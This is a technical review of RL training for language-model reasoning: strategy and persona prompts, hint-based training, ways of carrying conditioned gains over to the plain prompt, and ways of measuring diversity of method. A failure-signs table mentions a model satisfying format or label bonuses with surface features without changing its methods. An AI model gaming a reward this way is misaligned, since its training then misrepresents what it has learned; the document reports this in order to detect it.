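Conditions can also lose their effect during training in two ways that look alike from outside. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, sorted a model's solutions into types and measured how far each strategy prompt shifted the mix of types away from that of the plain prompt. A shrinking shift is good news if the plain prompt has taken up the strategy, and bad news if the strategy prompt has stopped working. They separate the two cases by calculating how much of the original gap the plain prompt has closed:

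ι = (plain now − plain at start) / (conditioned at start − plain at start)

Each term is the share of rollouts that use the strategy. Suppose the model uses it in 10% of plain rollouts and 60% of conditioned ones before training. If both shares are 55% after training, ι is 0.9 and the model has absorbed the strategy. If both are 12%, ι is 0.04 and the prompt has become useless. Cui and colleagues found both patterns in ordinary RLVR.

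Placebo instructions that were similar in length and form to the strategy prompts, but named no particular procedure, barely changed the types of solution. The strategy prompts produced 88% of the shift seen with full worked examples, so the model was responding to the prompts' content and not just to extra text. Any test of personas should include a similar placebo control.

### Mixed conditions in one group: NudgeRL

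*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* takes the opposite approach. Its method, NudgeRL, draws a strategy prompt separately for each rollout. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes two keywords for each problem, such as "Generating functions" and "Parity of sums". Each rollout is told to follow one of them, chosen at random, as its main approach. With probability 0.5, the rollout gets the plain prompt instead, a step called context dropout. A group of eight therefore contains on average four plain rollouts and two for each keyword.

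These subgroups are too small for separate comparisons. A given keyword appears in at most one of the eight rollouts more than a third of the time. NudgeRL instead keeps the two parts of the advantage and puts a weight λ on the second:

A = (r − condition mean) + λ (condition mean − group mean)

For plain rollouts, the advantage is r minus the group mean. GRPO's usual normalisation then rescales the advantages without changing their order. With λ = 1, the condition mean drops out and the formula becomes ordinary GRPO. With λ = 0, each conditioned rollout is compared only with others under the same condition, as in separate groups. Values of λ between 0 and 1 fall between these two designs, and values outside that range go beyond them.

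For the rewards in the earlier example, 1, 1, 1, 0 under A and 1, 0, 0, 0 under B, the condition means are 0.75 and 0.25 and the group mean is 0.5. The unnormalised advantages are:

| λ | Success under A | Success under B | Failure under A | Failure under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
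| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When λ is below 1, a success counts for more under B, where successes are rare, and when λ is above 1, it counts for more under A, where they are common. At λ = 3 the formula fails, because a success under B earns no more than a failure under A.

The paper proves that any λ above 0 and up to 2 keeps every success ahead of every failure. Take a success under a condition with mean m₁ and a failure under one with mean m₂. Their advantages differ by

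1 + (λ − 1)(m₁ − m₂)

Both means lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ − m₂ lies between −1 and 1. When λ is strictly between 0 and 2, λ − 1 is strictly between −1 and 1, so their product can't cancel the 1. At λ = 2, the difference could be zero only if m₁ were 0 and m₂ were 1, which is impossible because the first condition has a success and the second has a failure. At λ = 0, the guarantee fails. If one condition always succeeds and the other always fails, every advantage is 0, and the group provides no training signal on a problem where the conditions differ completely.

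The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps and compared it with GRPO at several group sizes. Accuracy is for a single attempt, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and compute is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations:

| Method | Rollouts per problem | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.402 | – | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.454 | 10.8 | 0.342 |
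| GRPO | 16 | 0.470 | 22.0 | 0.701 |
| GRPO | 32 | 0.487 | 44.7 | 1.421 |
| GRPO | 64 | 0.451 | 87.6 | 2.786 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 0.489 | 9.0 | 0.492 |

NudgeRL matched 32-rollout GRPO while using about a fifth of the tokens and just over a third of the compute. The token count includes the tokens used to write the keywords. At equal group size, NudgeRL needs 44% more compute than GRPO because it trains on each rollout a second time under the plain prompt, so that what the model found carries over to that prompt. It still uses less compute than 16-rollout GRPO, which it beat by 1.9 points.

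NudgeRL also outperformed GRPO with eight rollouts on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model (0.285 against 0.268) and in programming (0.335 against 0.308). On one competition geometry problem, the GRPO-trained model tried the shoelace formula, a quick way to find a polygon's area, in only one of 32 attempts and never reached the right answer. The NudgeRL-trained model solved the problem with that formula six times. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the mechanism, so it is weak evidence of how often such gains occur.

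The ablations use four of the five benchmarks, on which GRPO with eight rollouts scored 0.557 and the full NudgeRL method scored 0.598. Without dropout, when every rollout had a keyword, NudgeRL scored 0.537, below GRPO. Dropout rates of 0.25 and 0.75 gave 0.561 and 0.566. These results support keeping the plain prompt for some rollouts.

The full method's random keywords also beat keywords that the model wrote for itself, which gave 0.573, and top-ranked keywords, which gave only 0.552. The top-ranked keywords were the two out of five generated for each problem that most improved pass@16. The keyword writer failed about a third of a sample of the training problems in all 16 attempts, so its keywords weren't supplying solutions. Strong hints may make problems too easy, so that the model learns to succeed only with the hint.

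The result for λ is a reason to treat all these differences with caution. Accuracy was 0.556, 0.567 and 0.598 at λ = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. In the worked example, raising λ from 1.0 to 1.1 changes each advantage by only 5%, yet accuracy rose by 3.1 points, about three quarters of the total gain over GRPO. The settings list a single random seed, and three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. Random variation between training runs probably explains part of this jump, and it could equally explain the gap between random and self-written keywords. The main result is more reliable because it recurs across three models and two kinds of task.

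The chosen value of 1.1 also seems at odds with the aim of exploration, since it gives slightly less credit to successes under the harder condition. The researchers argue that the keywords already supply enough variety. The blending in *Stratified GRPO* corresponds roughly to a λ between 0 and 1, on the opposite side of ordinary GRPO from 1.1. The two studies don't directly conflict, because *Stratified GRPO* concerns an agent's own searches rather than prompts that the developer assigned, but they don't settle which value is best.

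### Several groups for one problem

A developer can avoid the choice by trying several conditions on the same problem and giving each its own group. Cui and colleagues do this with five strategy prompts and the plain prompt, because success rates under different strategies can be too far apart for a common average. The difficulty is the amount of compute required, since six groups of eight would take 48 rollouts per problem.

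The method samples in two stages. Each of the six prompts first gets two rollouts. An average of ten more rollouts per problem then go to the prompts where they are most likely to turn a group that all succeeded or all failed into a mixed one. To choose these prompts, the method estimates each prompt's success rate from the problem's difficulty, the prompt's record so far and the approaches that no rollout has tried yet. If the estimate is 20% and both early rollouts fail, the chance that one more will succeed drops to about 13%, and the next rollout may be more useful elsewhere. Pairs with one success and one failure already count as informative and get no more rollouts, so their advantages of +1 and −1 rest on only two rollouts.

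A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 36.9% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 34.6% for one trained with GRPO, also with 22 rollouts per problem. Among problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, it solved 26%, compared with 17% for the GRPO-trained model. The second comparison matters more for exploration, because ordinary sampling had produced no correct answers to reinforce on those problems. Careful allocation of the ten extra rollouts seems necessary, since spreading them at random gave 35.6% average accuracy, no better than the 35.9% without them.

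The five strategies came from the model's own solutions, and each had passed a test showing that it changed the model's approach. Five general instructions from outside, such as planning first or reasoning by analogy, solved only 19% of the previously failed problems. Outside keywords beat self-written ones in NudgeRL, which seems to contradict this result, but those keywords were specific to each problem, while these instructions were the same for all problems. Nobody had checked whether the self-written keywords had an effect. Sets may do better when they change the model's approach, whether they come from the model or from outside.

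No experiment here compares shared and mixed groups using the same added prompts. With at least four rollouts per condition, I expect separate comparisons to be safer, particularly for personas, whose success rates can differ widely. With only one or two, pooling is hard to avoid, and λ = 1 is a sensible default until someone repeats the λ experiment over several seeds.

### Signs of failure during training

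Average reward can keep rising while the conditions do nothing useful. A developer who records the condition of each rollout can watch for more specific signs:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Conditioned and plain rollouts use the same methods, and the plain ones have not changed | The model ignores the conditions |
| A placebo instruction of equal length changes the rollouts just as much | The content of the condition has no effect |
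| Format scores or label bonuses rise while the methods stay the same | The model satisfies the bonus with surface features |
| One condition supplies nearly all the successes on most problems | Pooled advantages mainly reflect how easy the condition is |
| Most groups within a condition are all right or all wrong | The condition is too easy or too hard, or has too few rollouts |
| Token entropy jumps or swings sharply | Training may be about to collapse |
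| Reward rises under the conditions but not under the plain prompt | The gains depend on the added text |

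## Transferring what conditioned rollouts find to the model without a prompt

Users give a trained model the plain prompt, but a developer who conditions the rollouts trains it largely on prompts that include a condition, such as a persona. Suppose a rollout with the persona "You are a bookkeeper" solves a problem in an unusual way. The ordinary update raises π(y | x, I), the probability of response y given problem x and condition I, which here is the persona. The update raises π(y | x), the probability under the plain prompt, only as a side effect, although this is the probability that matters after training.

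Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained two models with the first half of a reference solution added to each problem, then tested them on training problems with and without it. Without the half-solution, pass@8 fell by 27 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 11 for a 4-billion-parameter one. This gap is an extreme case, because half a solution would help any model and gives away far more than a persona or strategy prompt does.

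Developers can transfer behaviour learned under a condition to the plain prompt in three main ways. They can rely on the weights that the conditioned and plain policies share, train the model under the plain prompt on conditioned rollouts in proportion to their advantages, or train it under that prompt to imitate only the correct rollouts.

### From context distillation to self-distillation

Imitation is the oldest of these ideas. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues improved a model's behaviour with a prompt, then trained models to behave the same way without it, a technique called context distillation. It worked as well as the prompt and left more room for other text, which mattered when models could read only short inputs. In 2022 Charlie Snell and colleagues extended the technique to prompts with instructions, examples and space for intermediate reasoning. As Dilkes and colleagues point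 out, both teams kept the prompted model fixed and used no task reward.

In this literature, the model with the added text is the teacher and the model with the plain prompt is the student. In self-distillation, both are the same network with different inputs. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which distribution is P. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by geometry half the time and by algebra the other half, while the student uses geometry in only 1% of attempts. With the teacher as P, the divergence is 1.61, all of it because the student uses geometry too rarely. With the student as P, it is 0.64, mostly because the student uses algebra too often.

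On-policy self-distillation uses the student as P, so the student writes the rollouts, and training penalises tokens that the teacher would be unlikely to write. The method has spread quickly among developers of agents, and *PR-OPD* (2026) lists four named versions and several variants. The method avoids training the student on text unlike its own, but it loses most of the exploration, because an approach that appears once in 500 plain attempts will still be missing from nearly every group. For the conditions to widen the search, the teacher has to write at least some of the rollouts.

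### Relying on shared weights

The simplest objective rewards conditioned rollouts and leaves the transfer to chance:

J(θ) = E[R(y, x)], with I drawn from p(I) and y from π_θ(y | x, I)

θ is the model's weights, R is the reward, p(I) is the probability of choosing condition I, and E is the average over problems, conditions and rollouts.

There is some reason to expect transfer, because a conditioned prompt usually contains the whole plain prompt plus a sentence or two, so an update on one also changes the model's behavior on the other. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of training, that a learned preference for a strategy carries over to other prompts through the features they share with the training prompts. But the condition is also a feature of the training prompt, so a model may learn to use a strategy, such as looking for symmetry, only when told to.

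In two experiments with strategy prompts, shared weights transferred little to the model without a prompt. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* reports that its method, NudgeRL, scored 0.560 on four mathematics benchmarks without its transfer term, compared with 0.557 for ordinary GRPO. Dilkes and colleagues found a gain of 0.005 over DAPO, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.018.

Results with more informative text are mixed. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave agents information from a stronger model's successful attempts at the same task. Training only the conditioned policy raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a travel-planning benchmark to 44.1% when it was tested without that information, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a customer-service benchmark, the same approach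 failed when the added text listed only the names of the tools used. The agent learned to ignore the list, and the conditioned and plain policies soon became almost identical.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer a question, read a critique from a much larger model, and answer again. On two of three kinds of puzzle, rewarding both attempts produced no higher first-attempt accuracy than training without critiques did (0.352 against 0.373, and 0.384 against 0.385). On the third, first-attempt accuracy was 0.950 with critiques in training and 0.125 without. Because both attempts share the same weights, much of what the model learns from answering with a critique can apparently transfer to answering without one, but nobody has shown how to predict when it will.

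### Weighting conditioned rollouts by their advantage

NudgeRL includes a policy correction term that trains the plain prompt on responses written under its strategy keywords:

L_PC = −E[Â · log π_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from π(y | x, I)

Â is the rollout's normalised advantage. Minimising L_PC makes responses with a positive advantage more likely under the plain prompt and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full loss is L_RL + λ_PC · L_PC, where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss on the prompts that produced the rollouts. The correction's weight, λ_PC, is 0.1 in the main experiments.

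The term comes from Song and colleagues, who reached it by simplifying an exact formula. The teacher wrote the responses, so an unbiased estimate of the student's average reward has to multiply each reward by an importance weight:

w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, I)

This weight is a product over all the tokens in the response. For a 1,000-token response, w is about 0.00004 if every token is 1% less likely under the plain prompt, and about 21,000 if every token is 1% more likely, so a few responses can dominate an update. Song and colleagues dropped the weight, accepting some bias, and found that training was more stable and more accurate than with either the full weight or a clipped one.

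Song and colleagues also changed the baseline. If 95% of revised answers are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct 66% of the time, and comparing them with one another then gives no signal. They instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so reliable revisions can still train a model whose first attempts are unreliable. NudgeRL's mixed groups have a similar effect because about half of their rollouts use the plain prompt. A developer who gives each condition its own group would need a separate baseline for the transfer term.

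Without the importance weight, the offset discussed earlier no longer cancels, so an easy condition pulls answers to the plain prompt towards its typical wording. This could be a serious drawback with personas. For example, if the bookkeeper persona's correct solutions open with a remark about ledgers, the term reinforces the remark along with the method.

Song and colleagues report first-attempt accuracy of 0.802 on one logic puzzle, compared with 0.373 for GRPO, and 0.548 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 0.526. But much of the benefit came from the content of the critiques. The method did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. A persona contains no information about the model's mistakes, so these gains are a poor guide to what personas could achieve.

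NudgeRL's evidence bears more directly on personas but is weaker. Raising λ_PC from 0 to 0.1 increased accuracy by 3.8 points, but raising it to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0.536, below GRPO. Both results come from a single seed, so they need the same caution as those for λ. NudgeRL also reports that reward rose together under the keywords and the plain prompt, but this would probably have happened without any transfer, because half of the rollouts trained the plain prompt directly.

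### Imitating only the correct rollouts

Instruction-Conditioned Exploration (ICE), which Dilkes and colleagues published in August 2026, combines ordinary training on conditioned rollouts with imitation of the successful ones:

J = J_T − β_S · D(sg[π⁺(y | x, I)] ‖ π(y | x))

J_T is the average reward of rollouts under the training prompts, and π⁺ is the conditioned policy restricted to correct responses. sg (stop-gradient) means that the imitation term treats the teacher as fixed and updates only the student. β_S sets the strength of the imitation. In practice, the term raises log π(y | x) for each correct response and excludes incorrect ones.

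Policy correction uses failures as well as successes, and it gives more weight to rare successes. ICE's imitation term treats all correct responses to a problem alike, so it is less sensitive to how the developer divides the credit, but it gives no extra weight to the unusual solutions that the conditions were meant to find.

ICE conditions rollouts on the five strategy prompts described earlier, such as working backwards or looking for symmetry. Each group of eight rollouts uses every strategy prompt once and the plain prompt three times. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 14,100 competition problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They tested with the plain prompt on AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, and two 2025 rounds of HMMT, a university-run competition for school students. They chose which checkpoint to report using a separate set of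 200 training problems, which is fairer than choosing by benchmark score.

The table gives average accuracy for the smaller model over five random seeds:

| Method | Accuracy | Gain over DAPO | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.201 | – | – |
| DAPO | 0.244 | – | – |
| Conditioned training alone | 0.248 | 0.005 | −0.006 to 0.018 |
| Conditioned training and filtered distillation (β_S = 0.1) | 0.256 | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.016 |

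The full method's relative gain is 5.0%, and its average was higher on all five benchmarks. It is less clear that distillation was responsible, because it added 0.008 over conditioned training alone, with an interval (−0.003 to 0.016) that includes zero.

The apparent gains over DAPO also shrank as the researchers added seeds:

| Method | One seed | Three seeds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned training alone | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
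| With filtered distillation | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

After one seed, conditioned training alone looked better. This is a good reason to distrust single-run comparisons of transfer terms, including NudgeRL's.

Without the correctness filter, accuracy was 12.9% below DAPO's. This result comes from one seed, but it makes sense because the unfiltered term trains the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. Accuracy also varied with the imitation strength, β_S. In single runs, it was 14% below DAPO's at β_S = 0.5 and barely above DAPO's at 0.05.

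Dilkes and colleagues also tried rewarding the student directly, using importance weights. When they trained only the student this way, 62% of responses were hitting the length limit by step 400, compared with 2% under DAPO. Song and colleagues' objection to these weights therefore seems to hold for strategy prompts too.

The gain did not clearly extend to other settings. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, ICE scored 0.297 on the smaller model and DAPO scored 0.287, averaged over three seeds, but ICE was slightly behind in two of the seeds and its lead came entirely from the third. At 4 billion parameters, ICE scored 0.345 and DAPO 0.361. The interval for that difference runs from −0.036 to 0.008, so ICE may have lowered the score or had no effect.

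Dilkes and colleagues acknowledge most of the following weaknesses. Four of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and the fifth, MATH-500, was probably in the models' original training data. The researchers chose the final configuration partly based on a single-seed trial, so its result is somewhat optimistic. They compared ICE only with DAPO, not with another exploration method, so a different use of the same computing time might have done better. ICE needs no extra rollouts, but each training step takes about 35% more GPU time.

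### A test before training

Dilkes and colleagues suggest that a developer can predict whether ICE will help by measuring the untrained model's coverage with and without the strategy prompts. They sampled 256 responses to each of the 120 AIME and HMMT problems:

| Model and prompt | Pass@256, 1.7 billion parameters | Pass@256, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.512 | 0.633 |
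| Untrained, strategy prompts | 0.544 | 0.558 |
| After DAPO, plain prompt | 0.483 | 0.642 |
| After ICE, plain prompt | 0.475 | 0.642 |
| After ICE, strategy prompts | 0.508 | 0.617 |

The strategy prompts raised coverage in the smaller model, where ICE later helped, and lowered it in the larger one, where ICE did not. This makes sense because if the conditions don't make any new problems solvable, the teacher has few new solutions to pass on. Measuring coverage takes little compute, since it requires only sampling.

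But the rule is based on two models, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The smaller model's increase is about four problems, which could easily be chance. The larger model's decrease is nine problems, but the length limit cut off 21.6% of its plain responses before training, so the test partly measured which prompt led to shorter answers. Truncation might also explain some of the larger model's disappointing result after training. In the coverage samples, 9.7% of its responses reached the limit after ICE, compared with 1.2% after DAPO.

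The last two rows for the smaller model give the most direct evidence about transfer. After training, it solved 61 problems with the strategy prompts and 57 without them, so it apparently still needed the prompts to solve some problems. Its coverage without the prompts was no better than DAPO's, so its single-attempt accuracy improved but it didn't solve a wider range of problems.

### Hints and activation steering

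Training with hints is the closest comparison to training with personas, because hints are also removed after training. Researchers usually derive a hint from the solution to a particular problem, whereas the same persona or general strategy prompt can be used for every problem. Hints can therefore help the model solve problems on which every unprompted rollout fails, but they also make it easier for the model to succeed without learning anything general.

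*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with versions that add pseudocode or name the key idea. The models trained with these hints reached the same accuracy on the training examples after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. At that accuracy, they did about as well as the ordinary GRPO model on close variants of those examples, but worse on more distant ones. Naming the key idea resembles NudgeRL's use of keywords, so faster learning with keywords doesn't guarantee broader ability.

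In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) got better results by adding a hint only when every rollout from the plain prompt failed. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. Always giving hints resulted in 41.0%, not far above the untrained model's 38.4%. With a longer response limit, the method's lead over GRPO shrank to 0.3 points for this model but was 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

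Nath and colleagues also estimate how much one small update improves the chance of solving a problem with the plain prompt. For a problem the model has not solved, the improvement is proportional to

A · p² + (1 − p)ᵏ · Ã · p

Here p is the plain prompt's chance of success, k is the number of plain rollouts, and A and Ã are the average advantages of the plain and hinted rollouts. The first term comes from ordinary GRPO and the second from the hints. If p is 0.001 and k is 8, A is multiplied by one millionth and Ã by about one thousandth, so a hint can greatly speed up learning on a problem that the plain prompt almost never solves. Both terms are zero if p is zero, so this calculation does not support the idea that hints can transfer a solution the plain prompt could never produce.

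Unlike Song and colleagues, they weight hinted rollouts using an importance weight with the hinted probability in the denominator. They had to remove the usual clipping because training diverged after about 50 steps. They report that using the plain probability in the denominator was unstable, although this is close to the version Song and colleagues preferred. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the disagreement, so developers should test which weighting works in their own setup.

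Activation steering takes a different approach and leaves part of the hint's effect outside the model's weights. Le and colleagues' version, ASH (November 2026), gives half of the rollouts a half-solution and half the plain prompt. It also trains a steering vector v, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations at one layer for every token. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which v raises the log-probability of response y under the plain prompt. For each pair of a hinted response y_h and a plain response y_p, the vector's loss is

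−log σ(β [Δ(y_h) − Δ(y_p)])

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the vector makes hinted responses more likely relative to plain ones. It uses wrong responses as well as correct ones, because the aim is to capture how hints change the model's behaviour in general.

After training, the model receives the vector instead of a hint. On the training problems, the vector recovered about half of the pass@8 lost when the hint disappeared. The next table shows average pass@8 on four competition mathematics benchmarks:

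| Model | GRPO | ASH without the vector | ASH with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.3% | 30.5% | 35.2% |

For both Qwen models, training transferred very little of the gain to the weights. Most of it came from the vector, which the developer has to apply to every answer. The vector also raised coding scores by 1.5 to 3.0 points, although ASH had trained it only on mathematics. It seems to capture a general way of working more than the content of particular hints, which makes the technique more promising for personas and strategies. However, the other hint-based methods had no such vector, so some of ASH's lead over them may come from having this extra component.

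*Latent Harness* (2026) applies a similar idea to seven short behaviour instructions, such as breaking a problem into numbered steps. The researchers freeze the model and train only a shift in its activations, mainly on correct responses written under an instruction. The model with the shift receives exactly the plain prompts, so the instruction can't appear in them. For each instruction, the researchers specify a marker in advance that a program can count, such as the number of steps. A developer could use the same kind of marker to check whether a strategy has transferred.

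### Choosing a route and detecting failure

Filtered distillation with a low weight is the best starting point when a program can check the answers. Its advantage over shared weights alone is uncertain, but it is the only method with a gain across multiple seeds over ordinary training with strategy prompts, and it needs no importance weights. Policy correction is worth testing when rewards are graded rather than right or wrong, or when rare successes matter most. Activation steering suits a developer who can modify the model at inference.

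Penaloza and colleagues compared three kinds of added information and found that final performance tended to be lower when the policy given the information started further from the policy without it. This suggests that conditions transfer better when they keep the two policies close. A persona that changes the voice of every sentence moves them further apart without making the solution more useful, whereas a short strategy prompt may change the method while leaving most of the wording the same.

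A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, measure pass@256 with and without the conditions on a few hundred held-out problems, with a length limit that truncates few responses. Repeat the measurement with fresh samples. If the conditions reach no additional problems, change them or use ordinary training.
2. Take correct conditioned responses and compare their average log-probability per token under the conditioned and plain prompts. If the gap is large and comes mainly from tone or references to the persona, rewrite the condition.
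3. Run three versions with the same number of rollouts and at least three seeds each: ordinary training, conditioned training alone, and conditioned training with a transfer term. The second version shows what shared weights achieve, and the third shows what the term adds.
4. During training, test the same held-out problems under both prompts, and use the signs of failure listed earlier to tell whether the gains depend on the added text or the model ignores it.
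5. Watch the response length and the share of truncated responses. A sharp rise suggests that the transfer term is too strong or that its importance weights are unstable.
6. After training, repeat the pass@256 test. If the conditions still reach problems that the plain prompt misses, some of their benefit has not transferred. Read a sample of plain responses as well, since a persona's phrases and attitudes can carry over along with its methods.

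## Testing whether the answers differ in method or only in wording

Persona-conditioned rollouts help a model explore only if some of them solve the task in a new way. Suppose eight personas count the three-digit numbers that contain a 7. The bookkeeper writes about ledger entries and the carpenter about planks, but all eight split the count into cases by the position of the 7. The group has only surface diversity, meaning that the wording, tone or format varies while the method stays the same. If one persona instead subtracts the 648 numbers without a 7 from the 900 three-digit numbers, the group also has diversity of method.

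Most automatic measures of diversity respond to differences in both method and wording, and a persona changes a model's wording more easily than its method. A developer can use a series of tests to tell the two apart, though each test can miss something.

### Length, and variation within one persona

Length distorts many diversity scores. The compression ratio, for example, is the size of a set of responses divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. Long responses tend to repeat more, so a persona that only shortens responses can make them look more varied. Evaluators can correct for this by giving every condition the same word limit or by comparing only responses of similar length. But this can also hide a real difference in method, because some methods take less writing. For example, when counting the numbers that contain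 a 7, subtracting those without one takes two lines, while counting hundred by hundred takes about ten.

Even without personas, eight rollouts for one problem will differ, because the model samples its tokens at random. A developer therefore needs several rollouts per persona, to compare the variation between personas with the variation within one. da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They compute

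separation = (S_same − S_different) / S_same

where S_same is the average similarity between responses under the same persona, and S_different is the average between responses under different personas. For one model's captions of city photographs, the averages were 0.893 and 0.872, a separation of 2.3%.

An embedding reflects voice as well as method, so answers written in eight different voices can be far apart even if they all use the same method. The averages can also hide a persona that finds something new, since one unusual persona among 24 barely changes them. Some personas also produce much less varied responses than others. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five models write self-descriptions under personas of different genders and ethnic groups. They removed demographic terms that the responses had repeated from the prompt, then measured the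 average distance between responses under each persona. Nonbinary personas generally gave the least varied self-descriptions, and male personas gave some of the most varied.

### Counting methods

To measure diversity of method, a developer has to decide which solutions use the same method. Having people read the solutions is the most reliable way, but it is too slow for thousands of rollouts. The developer can instead have a language model compare solutions in pairs, then group those it judges to use the same method.

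Small error rates matter because even eight rollouts form 28 pairs. If all eight use the same method and the judge wrongly separates 5% of pairs, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, assuming independent errors. Putting solutions in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them makes these errors mostly harmless, but it makes false matches more damaging, because one is enough to merge two groups. If four rollouts use one method and four use another, 16 pairs combine different methods, and a 5% rate of false matches would merge the two groups 56% of the time under the same assumption.

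With personas, the judge's errors may also depend on the voice. Suppose the judge wrongly labels as different 5% of same-method pairs written in one voice and 20% of those written in two. Even if every rollout uses the same method, personas will appear to raise the share of pairs that use different methods by 15 points. A developer can check for this by labelling a few hundred pairs by hand, including pairs with the same method in two voices and pairs with two methods in the same voice. Having a model rewrite every solution in neutral prose before judging should also help, although the rewriting may remove a real difference in method. The definition of a method is also partly a choice. Sorting by the position of the 7 and counting hundred by hundred are two methods under a fine definition, but a coarser one would group them together as "case analysis".

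Once the solutions are in groups, the effective number of methods summarises them:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of rollouts that use method i. The quantity in brackets is the entropy of the methods, and its exponential is the number of equally common methods that would have the same entropy. For eight rollouts split 7 to 1 between two methods, the entropy is 0.117 + 0.260 = 0.377, and exp(0.377) is 1.46.

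| Eight rollouts | Rollouts per method | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Eight voices, one method | 8 | 1 |
| One method dominates | 7, 1 | 1.46 |
| Two methods, evenly split | 4, 4 | 2 |
| Four methods, twice each | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

Counting the methods would give 2 for both the even split and the 7–1 split, although the rarer method is close to disappearing in the 7–1 split.

The developer should repeat the calculation with only the correct rollouts, since RLVR reinforces those. If two of the four methods in the last row always fail, the effective number of correct methods is 2. Some of the remaining methods may still be unsound, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Comparisons also need equal numbers of rollouts, because larger samples tend to look more diverse. If a model uses eight methods equally often, a group of eight rollouts contains only about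 5.3 of them on average.

The effective number can also show where the diversity comes from. If every persona has the same number of rollouts, the contribution of the personas is

N_between = N_pooled / N_within

where N_pooled covers all the rollouts together and N_within is the exponential of the average entropy within a persona. Suppose four personas each use a method of their own every time. Then N_pooled is 4, N_within is 1, and N_between is 4. If each persona instead uses the same four methods equally often, N_pooled is still 4, but N_within is also 4 and N_between is 1, so the personas add nothing. Even a high N_between doesn't prove a gain, because the plain prompt might produce all four methods by itself. The developer has to compare N_pooled with the figure for an equal number of plain rollouts.

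### Coverage and placebo personas

The coverage test described earlier, which compares pass@k with and without the conditions, needs no judge of methods. Suppose the plain prompt solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another practically never. Its average pass@8 over the two problems is 42%. Suppose also that a persona almost never solves the first problem but solves the second in 20% of attempts. With four attempts from each prompt, the chance of solving each problem is 59%. Average accuracy on a single attempt is 10% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no benefit. (How far successes and failures overlap also determines how much several personas gain by voting.)

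Higher coverage does not prove that the methods changed. Coverage can also rise because a persona writes shorter solutions and so reaches the length limit less often, a problem that also affected the coverage test of Dilkes and colleagues. With many attempts, it can rise through lucky guesses. Coverage also misses new methods for problems that the plain prompt already solves, and these methods may later be valuable on harder problems.

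As a control, the developer can replace the personas with text that should have no bearing on the method, such as the name of a fruit or an irrelevant occupation. If the personas match the problems, as when a chemist answers chemistry questions, the developer can also shuffle them among the problems. If the results stay the same, the content of the personas does not matter. The personas may still help, since almost any change near the start of a prompt can move a model away from its usual answer, but random text would then work just as well. Shuffling can mislead when the personas are alike. An engineer and an accountant could both plausibly do arithmetic, so swapping them might change nothing even if their skills matter.

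### What personas change in practice

Measurements of wording and meaning suggest that much of the diversity from personas is shallow. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave two large models 100 creative-writing prompts, with no persona, a short one ("a PR manager") or a detailed version of the same one. They ran each condition with and without a word limit based on the length of a human answer. For both measures in the table, lower values mean more diversity:

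| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B, compression ratio | Llama-3.3-70B, similarity in meaning | DeepSeek-V3, compression ratio | DeepSeek-V3, similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 0.57 | 2.36 | 0.58 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.27 | 0.58 |
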